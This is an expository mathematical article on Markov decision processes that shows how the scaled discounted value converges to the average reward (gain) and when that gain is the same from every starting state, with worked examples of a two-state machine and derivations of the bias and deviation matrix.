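# Average reward as the limit of discounted value, and when the starting state stops mattering

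## Markov chains, rewards and two ways to score an endless run

A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. At each step, the system is in one of several states. A decision-maker picks an action and receives a reward, and the system moves at random to its next state. Firms use these models to decide how much stock to order, and engineers use them to design telecommunications protocols. In reinforcement learning, a program learns good actions in such a process by trial and error. The ideas developed in the 1940s and 1950s, and Feinberg and Shwartz, in *Handbook of Markov Decision Processes*, credit Ronald Howard's 1960 book with starting the systematic study of the subject.

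Many of these systems have no natural last step. A warehouse, for example, restocks for as long as the firm exists. To compare two ways of running it, we need to summarize an endless stream of rewards in a single number, and there are two standard ways to do this. The discounted value is the sum of all the rewards, with later rewards given less weight. The average reward, or gain, is the long-run reward per step. *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (2025) treats these as the canonical objectives, and for either one a computer can find a best policy in polynomial time when it has the full model.

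### From decisions to a Markov chain

A finite Markov decision process consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and the probability $p(s'|s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ next. It is called Markov because these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In general it may use the whole history of the process, the time step, or a coin flip. A stationary policy uses only the current state and applies the same rule at every step. Under either score, a finite process has a stationary policy that does as well as any other policy.

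QuantEcon's textbook chapter *Markov Decision Processes* uses John Rust's 1987 study of a bus workshop as an example. Each period, the superintendent decides whether to replace a bus's engine. The state is the mileage. Replacement costs money and resets the mileage to zero, while waiting lets the mileage climb by a random amount and risks a breakdown. "Replace the engine once it passes a certain mileage" is a stationary policy. Fixing a policy "closes the loop", in QuantEcon's phrase, because the superintendent has nothing left to decide and the mileage simply climbs and resets at random.

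What remains is a Markov chain, a process that hops between states with fixed probabilities, plus a reward attached to each state. For a policy $\pi$ that takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\pi(a|s)$, the chain's transition matrix and rewards are

$$P(s,s') = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\,p(s'|s,a), \qquad r(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\,r(s,a).$$

Both scores are easiest to understand on a chain small enough to solve by hand. Picture a machine that is either running (state 1) or under repair (state 2), with some maintenance policy already in force. A running machine is still running at the next step with probability 0.9 and breaks down with probability 0.1. A machine under repair comes back with probability 0.3 and stays in the shop with probability 0.7. It earns 4 for each step in state 1 and nothing in state 2:

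$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad r = \begin{pmatrix} 4 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix power $P^t$ gives the probabilities of being in each state $t$ steps later, and multiplying it by $r$ gives the expected reward at that step. Starting from state 1, the expected reward is $3 + 0.6^t$, which falls from 4 to 3.6, then 3.36, and so on. Starting from state 2, it is $3 - 3(0.6)^t$, which rises from 0 to 1.2, then 1.92, and so on. The 0.6 is the difference between 0.9 and 0.3, the chances of being in state 1 next from each of the two states. The gap between the two expected rewards shrinks to 60% of its size at each step, and after ten steps they are 3.006 and 2.982.

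### Where a chain settles

A recurrent class is a set of states that the chain cannot leave once inside, and within which it can get from any state to any other. States outside every recurrent class are transient. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, give an equivalent test: the expected number of visits to the starting state is infinite if that state is recurrent and finite if it is transient. A finite chain always has at least one recurrent class, because an endless run must visit some state infinitely often.

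In the machine example both states together form a single recurrent class. Add a third state, "being installed", which leads to state 1 and to which the machine never returns, and that state is transient. A more drastic change is to add a scrapyard. Suppose that at every step, running or not, the machine has a one-in-a-million chance of going to scrap for good. Now the scrapyard is the only recurrent class, and states 1 and 2 are both transient, even though the machine will probably spend hundreds of thousands of steps in them. The classification depends on which moves are possible and takes no account of how likely they are. (A chain may also have two or more recurrent classes, in which case the long-run average can depend on where the chain starts.)

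The period of a state is the greatest common divisor of the numbers of steps in which the chain can return to it. A running machine can still be running one step later, so the period of state 1 is 1, and the chain is aperiodic. A chain that switches between two states at every step can return only after 2, 4, 6, ... steps, so its period is 2. The probability of finding it in its starting state alternates between 1 and 0 and never converges, but the average over time does. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) uses the reward stream 1, 0, 1, 0, ... as an example, and its average is one half.

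A stationary distribution $\mu$ is a distribution over states that one step of the chain leaves unchanged, so that $\mu P = \mu$. For the machine this amounts to requiring that as much probability flows from state 1 to state 2 as flows back:

$$0.1\,\mu_1 = 0.3\,\mu_2, \qquad \mu_1 + \mu_2 = 1.$$

The first equation makes $\mu_1$ three times $\mu_2$, so $\mu = (0.75, 0.25)$. The average length of each spell gives the same answer. A running spell ends with probability 0.1 per step, so it lasts 10 steps on average. A repair lasts 3⅓ steps on average, so running takes up 10 of every 13⅓ steps, or three quarters of the time.

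A chain with one recurrent class has exactly one stationary distribution, which puts no weight on transient states and equals the long-run fraction of time in each state. For a general chain these fractions go into the limiting matrix

$$P^* = \lim_{N\to\infty} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} P^t,$$

whose row for a given starting state lists the fractions of time that the chain spends in each state from that start. Feinberg and Shwartz note that this limit always exists, periodic chains included, because of the averaging. For the machine both rows are $(0.75, 0.25)$.

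### Why a plain sum will not do

The total reward from an endless run is usually infinite, which makes this obvious score for a policy hard to use. The machine's expected total over the first $N$ steps is very nearly $3N + 2.5$ from state 1 and $3N - 7.5$ from state 2, and both grow without bound. If a running machine earned 8 instead of 4, the total would still be infinite, so it would not reflect even that large an improvement.

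Even when total reward is bounded, a score that doesn't penalize delay can lead an agent that runs forever to put off acting indefinitely. Hutter describes an agent whose only reward comes when it first takes a certain action. If it does so at step $k$, it gets $(k-1)/k$, so the total never exceeds 1. With a deadline at step $m$, the best plan is to wait until step $m$. As $m$ goes to infinity, that plan becomes waiting forever, which earns zero.

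Howard's remedy for the infinite sum was to divide by the number of steps before taking the limit. The gain from starting state $s$ is

$$g(s) = \lim_{N\to\infty} \frac{1}{N}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} r(S_t) \,\Big|\, S_0 = s\right],$$

where $S_t$ is the state at step $t$. In matrix form, as in *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026), a recent paper on how much data such problems take to learn, the gain is the limiting matrix times the reward vector, $g = P^* r$. For a chain with a single recurrent class that is just the rewards weighted by the stationary distribution. The machine's gain is therefore $0.75 \times 4 + 0.25 \times 0 = 3$, from either start. The convergence is easy to watch. Over 100 steps the average is 3.025 from state 1 and 2.925 from state 2; over 10,000 steps it is 3.00025 and 2.99925.

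Discounting, which Richard Bellman studied in the 1950s and David Blackwell took up in 1962, keeps the sum and tames it. With a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, a reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ times its face value, and the discounted value is

$$V_\gamma(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(S_t) \,\Big|\, S_0 = s\right].$$

The weights $1, \gamma, \gamma^2, \ldots$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so if no reward is larger in size than $r_{\max}$, no discounted value is larger in size than $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Computing the value doesn't require an infinite sum either. The value of a state is its reward now plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the next state, a relation that goes by the name of the Bellman equation. For the machine it reads

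$$V_\gamma(1) = 4 + \gamma\,[0.9\,V_\gamma(1) + 0.1\,V_\gamma(2)], \qquad V_\gamma(2) = \gamma\,[0.3\,V_\gamma(1) + 0.7\,V_\gamma(2)].$$

These are two linear equations in two unknowns. For any finite chain, the solution is $V_\gamma = (I - \gamma P)^{-1} r$, where $I$ is the identity matrix.

| $\gamma$ | $1/(1-\gamma)$ | $V_\gamma(1)$ | $V_\gamma(2)$ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 7.4 | 1.7 | 5.7 |
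| 0.9 | 10 | 32.2 | 23.5 | 8.7 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 302.5 | 292.6 | 9.9 |

### How far ahead a discount factor reaches

Sometimes the problem itself determines the discount factor. A firm that faces an interest rate of $i$ per period should discount next period's profit by a factor of $1/(1+i)$, as in QuantEcon's inventory model. A discount factor of 0.99 therefore corresponds to an interest rate of about 1% per period.

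The discount factor $\gamma$ can also represent the chance that the process continues. Suppose that after each step the process ends with probability $1-\gamma$, whatever its state. The reward at step $t$ arrives only if the process has survived $t$ chances to end, which has probability $\gamma^t$. The expected *undiscounted* total up to the random end therefore equals the discounted value of the endless process. The expected number of rewards before the end is $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) therefore classifies discounted problems as finite-horizon and treats their usual "infinite-horizon" label as a mistake. Dewanto and Gallagher caution that a constant $\gamma$ describes the stopping risk badly if that risk depends on the state or the action, as it would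 for a machine that some operators treat more roughly than others.

So a discount factor of 0.99 gives a horizon of about 100 steps, though the figure $1/(1-\gamma)$ is best taken as an order of magnitude. For the machine, the first 100 rewards, undiscounted, add up to 302.5 from state 1 and 292.5 from state 2, almost exactly the last row of the table. But about 37% of the total discount weight lies beyond step 100. Hutter also measures the horizon by the number of steps that carry half the weight, $\ln 2/\ln(1/\gamma)$, which is about 69 for $\gamma = 0.99$. A precise value needs many more steps. The rewards from step $\tau$ onwards can contribute at most $\gamma^\tau r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, and with $r_{\max} = 4$ this bound drops below 1 only at $\tau = 597$.

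### Which score suits which problem

Discounting is the correct description when the situation includes interest or a real risk of stopping. In the scrapyard example, a one-in-a-million chance of scrapping at every step is equivalent to a discount factor of 0.999999, and the machine's expected lifetime earnings are about 3 million. Its gain is zero, because it works for only a finite time and is scrap forever after. All maintenance policies would therefore tie if ranked by gain. More generally, the gain ignores rewards in transient states, so two policies that end in the same routine tie even if one wastes a thousand steps getting there.

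The case for the gain is strongest when nothing in the problem determines the discount factor. Boutilier and Puterman (1995), in *Process-Oriented Planning and Average-Reward Optimality*, illustrate this with an office robot that fetches mail, brings coffee and keeps a lab tidy. Their model has 400 states, built from the robot's location, the tidiness of the lab and four yes-or-no facts such as whether a coffee request is outstanding. Mail keeps arriving and the lab keeps getting messy, so the robot never reaches a goal after which it can stop, and reward per unit time is the natural measure. Discounting would require choosing a factor, and Boutilier and Puterman warn that a small one favours quick rewards over long-term gain, while a factor close to 1 makes the algorithms converge slowly.

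People often discount such problems anyway, largely for mathematical convenience. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a tutorial, gives the usual justification that with bounded rewards and $\gamma < 1$ the sum is finite and the Bellman equation defines a contraction. Each round of updating shrinks the distance between any two guesses at the values to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size, so repeated updating must converge to the right answer. The gain has no such automatic guarantee, and its theory also depends on how many recurrent classes the chain has.

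The discounted objective and the gain are both weighted averages of the rewards, up to a constant factor. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) writes the discounted objective as $1/(1-\gamma)$ times an average in which each state's weight is the *discounted* fraction of time the chain spends there. The gain weights the same rewards by the ordinary long-run fractions. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted fraction for the machine's running state is 0.80 if the machine starts out running and 0.59 if it starts in the shop. The long-run fraction is 0.75 from either starting state.

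In the table, the advantage of starting in state 1 rises from 5.7 at $\gamma = 0.5$ to 9.9 at $\gamma = 0.99$, so the starting state makes a larger difference to the total discounted reward when discounting is weaker. The gain, however, is 3 wherever the machine starts, which makes the two scores look less closely related.

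## Why the scaled discounted value converges to the average reward

As γ approaches 1, the machine's discounted values grow roughly in proportion to 1/(1−γ). Multiplying by 1−γ cancels this growth and gives the scaled discounted value, which is comparable in size to one step's reward. At γ = 0.99, the values for the two starting states, 302.5 and 292.6, become 3.025 and 2.926, both close to the machine's gain of 3. Their difference shrinks from 9.9 to about 0.1.

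### One reward sequence, two averages

The convergence doesn't depend on Markov chains to begin with, so take any fixed sequence of rewards $r_0, r_1, r_2, \ldots$ The scaled sum

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t$$

is a weighted average of the rewards, since the weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ add up to 1. At γ = 0.9 the first reward has weight 0.1 and the eleventh has weight 0.035, about a third as much. At γ = 0.99 the two weights are 0.01 and 0.009. As γ rises, the weights become smaller and flatter, and the average spreads over more of the sequence.

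The other way to average is to give the first $N$ rewards equal weight and ignore the rest, which gives the running average $A_N = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} r_t$. The limit of the running averages as $N$ grows is called the Cesàro limit of the sequence, after Ernesto Cesàro. The limit of the discounted averages as γ approaches 1 is called the Abel limit, after Niels Henrik Abel. Control theorists still use both names, for example in *LP Based Upper and Lower Bounds for Cesàro and Abel Limits* (Avrachenkov, Gaitsgory and Gamertsfelder, 2022).

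An exact formula connects the two. Each reward is the difference between two successive totals, $r_t = (t+1)A_{t+1} - tA_t$. Substituting this into the discounted sum and regrouping gives

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t \;=\; \sum_{N=1}^{\infty} (1-\gamma)^2 N\gamma^{N-1}\, A_N.$$

The weights on the right are positive and add up to 1, so the discounted average is a weighted average of the running averages. For any fixed $N$, the total weight on $A_1, \ldots, A_N$ goes to zero as γ approaches 1. So if the running averages converge to $L$, nearly all the weight ends up on averages close to $L$, and the discounted average converges to $L$ as well.

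If the running averages don't converge, they still have a lower and an upper limit, the lowest and highest levels to which they return again and again. The discounted averages can't range more widely in the long run than the running averages from which they are built. Bishop, Feinberg and Zhang (2013), in *Examples concerning Abel and Cesàro limits*, write this as

$$\underline{C} \le \underline{A} \le \overline{A} \le \overline{C},$$

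where $C$ stands for Cesàro, $A$ for Abel, and the bars mark lower and upper limits.

The converse is harder to prove and needs a condition. G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood proved that if the Abel limit exists and the sequence is bounded above or below, then the Cesàro limit exists and equals the Abel limit. The sequence 1, −2, 3, −4, … shows why some bound is necessary. Its discounted average is $(1-\gamma)/(1+\gamma)^2$, which tends to 0 as $\gamma \to 1$, but its running averages eventually alternate between values near ½ and −½.

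Jovan Karamata's proof of the converse is short enough to sketch. Add a constant so that no reward is negative, and suppose that the discounted averages converge to $L$. Applying this to γ², γ³ and so on shows that, for every polynomial $p$,

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\, p(\gamma^t) \;\to\; L\int_0^1 p(x)\,dx.$$

We then set $\gamma = e^{-1/N}$ and replace $p$ by the function that equals $1/x$ between $1/e$ and 1 and equals 0 below $1/e$. The factor $1/\gamma^t$ cancels the discounting up to step $N$, and all later terms are zero. The left side is then almost exactly the running average over $N$ steps, and the right side is $L$. This function is not a polynomial, but polynomials can bound it from above and below with arbitrarily small area between them. Because no reward is negative, these bounds also hold for the sums.

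### A bounded sequence with no average

Even a sequence of 0s and 1s may have neither limit. Bishop and colleagues use blocks whose lengths are successive factorials: one 0, two 1s, six 0s, twenty-four 1s, 120 0s, and so on. Each block is much longer than all the earlier blocks combined, so the running average is close to the block's value by the end of the block. The average is 0.79 after 33 steps, 0.17 after 153, 0.85 after 873 and 0.13 after 5,913.

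Flattening the weights doesn't make the discounted average converge, because for every γ there is a longer block still to come. The discounted average is about 0.34 when the horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ is 2,600 steps and about 0.68 when it is 19,600. Bishop and colleagues prove that both averages swing more and more widely, with lower limits of 0 and upper limits of 1.

The failure can be much harder to notice. Hutter gives a sequence whose blocks only double in length: one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s, and so on. Its running averages swing between ⅓ and ⅔ forever, so by the Hardy–Littlewood theorem its discounted averages can't converge as γ approaches 1. But they stay between about 0.497 and 0.503, and someone who computed a few of them could easily conclude that they were converging to one half.

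A decision process can produce any of these sequences even if it has only one state. Bishop and colleagues give that state two actions, with rewards 1 and 0, and let the policy choose between them according to the time step. So a finite set of states doesn't guarantee a limit on its own, and the proof has to use the fact that the policy is stationary.

### Why a finite chain does have a limit

Under a stationary policy, the expected reward at step $t$ is the vector $P^t r$, with one entry for each starting state, and the discounted value is $V_\gamma = (I-\gamma P)^{-1}r$. Brown University's lecture notes *Blackwell Optimality* point out that each entry of this inverse is a rational function of $\gamma$ (a ratio of two polynomials). Each entry of the scaled value $(1-\gamma)V_\gamma$ is therefore rational too, and it stays between the smallest and largest rewards. A rational function that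 stays bounded near $\gamma = 1$ must have a limit there, because it has only finitely many turning points and so cannot keep oscillating as the block sequences do.

The scaled discounted value therefore converges. The expected rewards are bounded, so the Hardy–Littlewood theorem applies and their running averages converge to the same limit, which is the gain. The same argument with a reward of 1 in one state and 0 everywhere else proves that the limiting matrix $P^*$ exists, even if the chain is periodic.

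This proof is complete, but it doesn't show how close γ must be to 1 for the scaled value to be a good estimate of the gain. To find that out, we have to see what the inverse consists of.

### Splitting the inverse

The matrix $I-\gamma P$ has an inverse for every γ below 1 but not at γ = 1, where $I-P$ sends the vector of all ones to zero because each row of $P$ adds up to 1. Avrachenkov, Filar and Haviv, in *Singular Perturbations of Markov Chains and Decision Processes*, describe this singularity as a pole of order 1, meaning that the inverse grows like $1/(1-\gamma)$ as γ approaches 1. The aim is to separate the part of the inverse that grows from the part that stays finite.

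Three relations do most of the work. One more step of the chain, taken before or after the long run, doesn't change the long-run fractions of time, so $PP^* = P^*P = P^*$. Averaging the powers of $P$ in $P^tP^* = P^*$ then gives $P^*P^* = P^*$. With these we can multiply out

$$(P^t - P^*)(P - P^*) = P^{t+1} - P^* - P^* + P^* = P^{t+1} - P^*,$$

and it follows by induction that $(P-P^*)^t = P^t - P^*$ for every $t \ge 1$. The exception is $t = 0$, where the left side is $I$ and the right side is $I - P^*$.

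Now expand the inverse as a sum of powers and replace each $P^t$ with $t \ge 1$ by $(P-P^*)^t + P^*$:

$$(I-\gamma P)^{-1} = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^tP^t = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t(P-P^*)^t + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}P^*.$$

The first sum is $(I-\gamma(P-P^*))^{-1}$, and $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ equals $1/(1-\gamma) - 1$. So

$$(I-\gamma P)^{-1} = \frac{P^*}{1-\gamma} + \Big[\big(I-\gamma(P-P^*)\big)^{-1} - P^*\Big].$$

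All the growth is in the first term, provided that the bracket stays finite at γ = 1. That requires $I-P+P^*$ to have an inverse. Suppose some vector $x$ satisfies $(I-P+P^*)x = 0$. Multiplying on the left by $P^*$ leaves $P^*x = 0$, so the equation reduces to $x = Px$. Then $x = P^tx$ for every $t$, and averaging over $t$ gives $x = P^*x = 0$. Since only the zero vector goes to zero, the matrix has an inverse, and the bracket converges to

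$$H = (I-P+P^*)^{-1} - P^*.$$

The inverse in this formula is called the fundamental matrix, and $H$ is called the deviation matrix. Sladký's *On the Set of Optimal Controls for Markov Chains with Rewards* (1974) cites Blackwell for the fact that the fundamental matrix always exists. In his 1962 abstract, reprinted in Celebratio Mathematica, Blackwell describes his method as treating a discount factor of 1 as a limiting case of smaller ones, and calls it simpler than Howard's.

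Multiplying the identity by the reward vector gives the result for discounted values:

$$V_\gamma = \frac{g}{1-\gamma} + h + \varepsilon_\gamma, \qquad g = P^*r, \quad h = Hr,$$

where $\varepsilon_\gamma$ goes to zero as γ approaches 1. Multiply through by $1-\gamma$ and only $g$ survives in the limit. Nothing in the derivation assumes that the chain is aperiodic or has only one recurrent class. If there are several classes, the vector $g$ may have different entries for different starting states, and each scaled value converges to its own entry.

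### The bias and its equation

The vector $h$ is the bias, the lasting head start or handicap from beginning in a given state. Nazarathy (2014), in *Advanced Finite Regular Markov Chains*, writes the deviation matrix of an aperiodic chain as the sum of $P^t - P^*$ over all $t$. Its entries therefore count expected visits to each state, over and above what the long-run rate would give. For the machine,

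$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 0.625 & -0.625 \\ -1.875 & 1.875 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A machine that starts running spends 0.625 more steps running than the long-run rate implies, which adds 2.5 to its total reward at 4 per step. A machine that starts in the shop spends 1.875 fewer steps running, which lowers its total by 7.5. So $h = (2.5, -7.5)$, which matches the constants in the machine's undiscounted totals, $3N+2.5$ and $3N-7.5$.

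It isn't necessary to compute $H$, or even $P^*$, to find the bias. Put the expansion of $V_\gamma$ into the Bellman equation $V_\gamma = r + \gamma PV_\gamma$:

$$\frac{g}{1-\gamma} + h + \varepsilon_\gamma = r + \frac{\gamma Pg}{1-\gamma} + \gamma Ph + \gamma P\varepsilon_\gamma.$$

Since $Pg = PP^*r = P^*r = g$, the two large terms differ by exactly $g$. Letting γ go to 1 leaves

$$g + h = r + Ph.$$

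In this equation, the gain for one step plus the head start at the present state equals the reward now plus the expected head start at the next state. For a running machine, the left side is 3 + 2.5 and the right side is 4 + 0.9 × 2.5 − 0.1 × 7.5, so both sides equal 5.5.

Adding the same constant to every entry of $h$ leaves the equation true, so when the chain has one recurrent class, the equation determines only the differences between states. Sladký adds two conditions, $Pg = g$ and $P^*h = 0$, and shows that for any finite chain the three together have exactly one solution. The condition $P^*h = 0$ means that the bias averages to zero over the long run. For the machine, this average is 0.75 × 2.5 − 0.25 × 7.5 = 0.

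In practice it is easier to set one entry of $h$ to zero and solve for relative values, as Nazarathy suggests. With the value of the shop at zero, the machine's two equations are

$$g + h(1) = 4 + 0.9\,h(1), \qquad g = 0.3\,h(1).$$

The solution gives the gain, $g = 3$, and the exact advantage of starting in state 1, $h(1) = 10$, without a discount factor.

### The full series

The term $\varepsilon_\gamma$ has a formula too. It is convenient to replace the discount factor by the interest rate $\rho = (1-\gamma)/\gamma$ that corresponds to it. Bruce Miller and Arthur Veinott published the resulting expansion in 1969:

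$$V_\gamma = (1+\rho)\left[\frac{P^*r}{\rho} + Hr - \rho H^2r + \rho^2H^3r - \cdots\right].$$

This is a Laurent series, a power series that also contains negative powers, and its only negative power is $1/\rho$. Because $(1+\rho)/\rho$ equals $1/(1-\gamma)$, the first term is again $g/(1-\gamma)$. The next term is $h$ times a factor that tends to 1. The remaining terms come from expanding the inverse of $\rho I + (I-P)$ as a geometric series on the part of the space where $I-P$ has an ordinary inverse, and $H$ is the inverse of $I-P$ on that part.

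The series converges when ρ is smaller than the absolute value of every nonzero eigenvalue of $I-P$. (An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a vector whose direction it leaves unchanged.) The machine's transition matrix has eigenvalues 1 and 0.6, so $I-P$ has eigenvalues 0 and 0.4, and the expansion is valid for ρ below 0.4, or γ above about 0.714. The decomposition into gain, bias and a remainder holds for every γ, but when γ is below that threshold, the remainder can't be written as this series.

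The later terms give a way to rank policies that have the same gain and bias. *Sensitive optimality criteria in countable state dynamic programming* (Hordijk and Sladky, 1975) extends a partial version of the series to chains with infinitely many states, under extra conditions.

The series also explains a difficulty for programs that learn discounted values from experience. *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Schneckenreither, 2020) observes that the gain term usually makes up by far the largest part of a discounted value and is often identical in every state. At γ = 0.999, the machine's values are 3,002.5 and 2,992.5. Both include the same gain term of 3,000, which doesn't help the program decide which state is better. Schneckenreither proposes estimating the average reward separately and having the program learn what remains.

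### How fast the machine converges

For the machine we can write everything down exactly. Subtracting one of its Bellman equations from the other gives

$$V_\gamma(1) - V_\gamma(2) = 4 + 0.6\gamma\,[V_\gamma(1) - V_\gamma(2)],$$

so the difference is $4/(1-0.6\gamma)$. It rises with γ but never passes 10, the difference between the two entries of the bias. The scaled difference is $1-\gamma$ times as large and goes to zero. The two scaled values are

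$$(1-\gamma)V_\gamma(1) = 3 + \frac{1-\gamma}{1-0.6\gamma}, \qquad (1-\gamma)V_\gamma(2) = 3 - \frac{3(1-\gamma)}{1-0.6\gamma}.$$

| $\gamma$ | Scaled value from state 1 | Scaled value from state 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.217 | 2.348 | 0.870 |
| 0.99 | 3.025 | 2.926 | 0.099 |
| 0.999 | 3.002 | 2.993 | 0.010 |

When γ is close to 1, the error is about $(1-\gamma)h$, so raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 makes it about ten times smaller. Starting in the shop gives about three times the error of starting in the running state because its bias is three times as large. The approximation is still rough at γ = 0.9, where it gives scaled values of 3.25 and 2.25.

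The size of the bias depends on how far the rewards are from the gain and on how long the effect of the starting state lasts. The second eigenvalue, which is 0.6 for the machine, determines how quickly that effect fades. The machine's expected reward at time $t$ differs from 3 by $0.6^t$ or $-3(0.6)^t$, depending on the starting state. The powers of 0.6 sum to 1/(1−0.6) = 2.5, so the corresponding biases are 2.5 and −7.5.

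Suppose that breakdowns and repairs both happen at a tenth of the original rate, with probabilities 0.01 and 0.03 per step. The machine still runs three quarters of the time and its gain is still 3, but the second eigenvalue is now 0.96 and the bias is ten times as large, (25, −75). At γ = 0.99 the scaled values are 3.202 and 2.395, about as far from the gain as the original machine's at γ = 0.9. How close γ must be to 1 for the scaled values to be near the gain therefore depends on the chain. For this family of machines, the horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ has to be long compared with $1/(1-\lambda)$, where λ is the second eigenvalue.

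The running average converges at a similar rate. Its error after $N$ steps is about $h/N$, so the original machine's 100-step averages nearly match its scaled values at γ = 0.99.

Hordijk (1974), in *On the Convergence of the Average Expected Return in Dynamic Programming*, uses this pairing of $n$ steps with the discount factor $1-1/n$ for a harder case, in which the decision-maker may choose a different policy for each horizon and each discount factor. He compares the best achievable $n$-step average with the best scaled discounted value at $1-1/n$. Going from $n-1$ steps to $n$ multiplies the difference between them by $1-1/n$ and adds a term of order $1/n^2$, so the difference goes to zero.

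The argument works only if the best scaled values change smoothly as γ approaches 1. They do in a finite process, because a single stationary policy is best for all γ close enough to 1, and its values follow the series of Miller and Veinott. With infinitely many states, the Abel and Cesàro limits of the best values can differ, and *Lack of Equality between Abel and Cesàro Limits in Discrete Optimal Control* (Shvartsman, 2020) gives an example.

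### States that alternate

One might expect periodic chains to cause trouble, because their powers $P^t$ never converge. Take two states that alternate at every step, with a reward of 1 in the first and 0 in the second. From the first state the rewards are 1, 0, 1, 0, …, and the discounted value is $1+\gamma^2+\gamma^4+\cdots = 1/(1-\gamma^2)$. From the second state everything comes one step later. Scaling by $1-\gamma$ gives

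$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\gamma}{1+\gamma},$$

and both tend to ½. They are 0.526 and 0.474 at γ = 0.9, then 0.5025 and 0.4975 at γ = 0.99.

This chain's second eigenvalue is −1, so the powers of $P$ do not converge. But the discounted sum turns an eigenvalue λ into $1/(1-\gamma\lambda)$, which is large only if λ is close to 1. For λ = −1 it is about ½ when γ is close to 1, because neighbouring discount weights are then nearly equal and alternating rewards almost cancel. The scaled discounted value therefore converges faster for this chain than for the machine.

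Periodicity changes what the bias means. From the first state, the total reward after $N$ steps exceeds $N/2$ by ½ when $N$ is odd and by 0 when $N$ is even. This excess never converges, and the bias of ¼ is its average over time. From the second state, the bias is −¼. Schneckenreither uses the same pattern with rewards of 2, where a single choice determines whether the agent receives 2, 0, 2, 0, … or 0, 2, 0, 2, … Both streams have a gain of 1, but the first has a bias of 0.5 and the second a bias of −0.5, because the first gives its rewards earlier.

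### Fixed discounting at ever later times

Hutter's comparison of average and discounted reward concerns a different limit. Hutter keeps the discounting fixed and asks whether the value at step $k$ converges as $k$ goes to infinity. This value counts only the rewards from step $k$ onwards, with weights scaled to add up to 1. For the rewards 1, 0, 1, 0, … and a fixed γ, it is $1/(1+\gamma)$ at every odd step and $\gamma/(1+\gamma)$ at every even one. With γ = 0.9 it alternates between 0.526 and 0.474 forever, although the average reward is ½. The previous limit removed this difference by raising γ, which spreads the weight over more rewards, but here γ is fixed and the difference remains however large $k$ is.

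Longer blocks make the disagreement worse. If the sequence is one 1, two 0s, three 1s, four 0s and so on, the average reward is again ½. The blocks eventually become far longer than any fixed horizon, so the discounted value is nearly 1 at the start of a late block of 1s and nearly 0 at the start of a late block of 0s.

Hutter shows that, for bounded rewards and any discount weights that never increase and have a finite sum, the average reward and the scaled discounted value at age $k$ converge to the same limit as $k$ grows, provided both limits exist. If the horizon grows at least in proportion to $k$, a limit for the average guarantees one for the discounted value, and if it grows at most in proportion to $k$, a limit for the discounted value guarantees one for the average.

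Ordinary discounting with a constant γ has a constant horizon, so only the second guarantee applies to it. Weights of $1/(k(k+1))$ give a horizon roughly equal to the agent's age, so both guarantees apply. With those weights, the late discounted value of the sequence with steadily lengthening blocks does converge to ½.

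## When the average reward is the same from every starting state

The scaled discounted value of a finite chain always has a limit, but the limit can differ between starting states, depending on where the chain can settle. For the machine, and usually for small examples, it is the same from every starting state, so it is easy to confuse having a limit with having the same limit from every start.

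### Chains with one recurrent class

If a finite chain has only one recurrent class, its gain is the same from every state. This follows from $g = Pg$, which makes the gain from each state an average of the gains from the states that can come next. If a state has the highest gain, every state that can come next must also have the highest gain, because otherwise the average would be lower. The chain therefore cannot leave the set of states with the highest gain, and any set that a finite chain cannot leave contains a recurrent class. By the same argument, the set of states with the lowest gain also contains one. Since there is only one recurrent class, it lies in both sets, so the highest and lowest gains are equal.

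This works for any rewards, including a reward of 1 in one state and 0 everywhere else. The gain is then a single column of $P^*$, so every column of $P^*$ is constant and all its rows are identical. Because $P^*P = P^*$, the common row is a stationary distribution. It is in fact the only one, $\mu$, and

$$g(s) = \sum_{s'} \mu(s')\,r(s') = \mu\cdot r \quad\text{for every } s.$$

Transient states don't change this. If the machine starts in its "being installed" state and earns nothing there, its gain is still 3. The step without reward lowers the bias to −0.5, compared with 2.5 for the running state, and the scaled discounted value from installation is 2.994 at γ = 0.99. Periodicity doesn't matter either. The two alternating states from the previous section form one recurrent class, and both rows of their limiting matrix are (½, ½).

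### Two places to end up

Now take a starting state that pays nothing and leads with equal chance to one of two absorbing states, meaning states that the chain never leaves. One pays 1 at every step and the other pays 0:

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad r = \begin{pmatrix} 0\\1\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The state stops changing after the first step, so $P^* = P$. The rows of $P^*$ differ, and the gains from the three states are 0.5, 1 and 0. The scaled discounted values are γ/2, 1 and 0. As γ approaches 1, they converge to the gains, as the expansion requires, so they still depend on the starting state.

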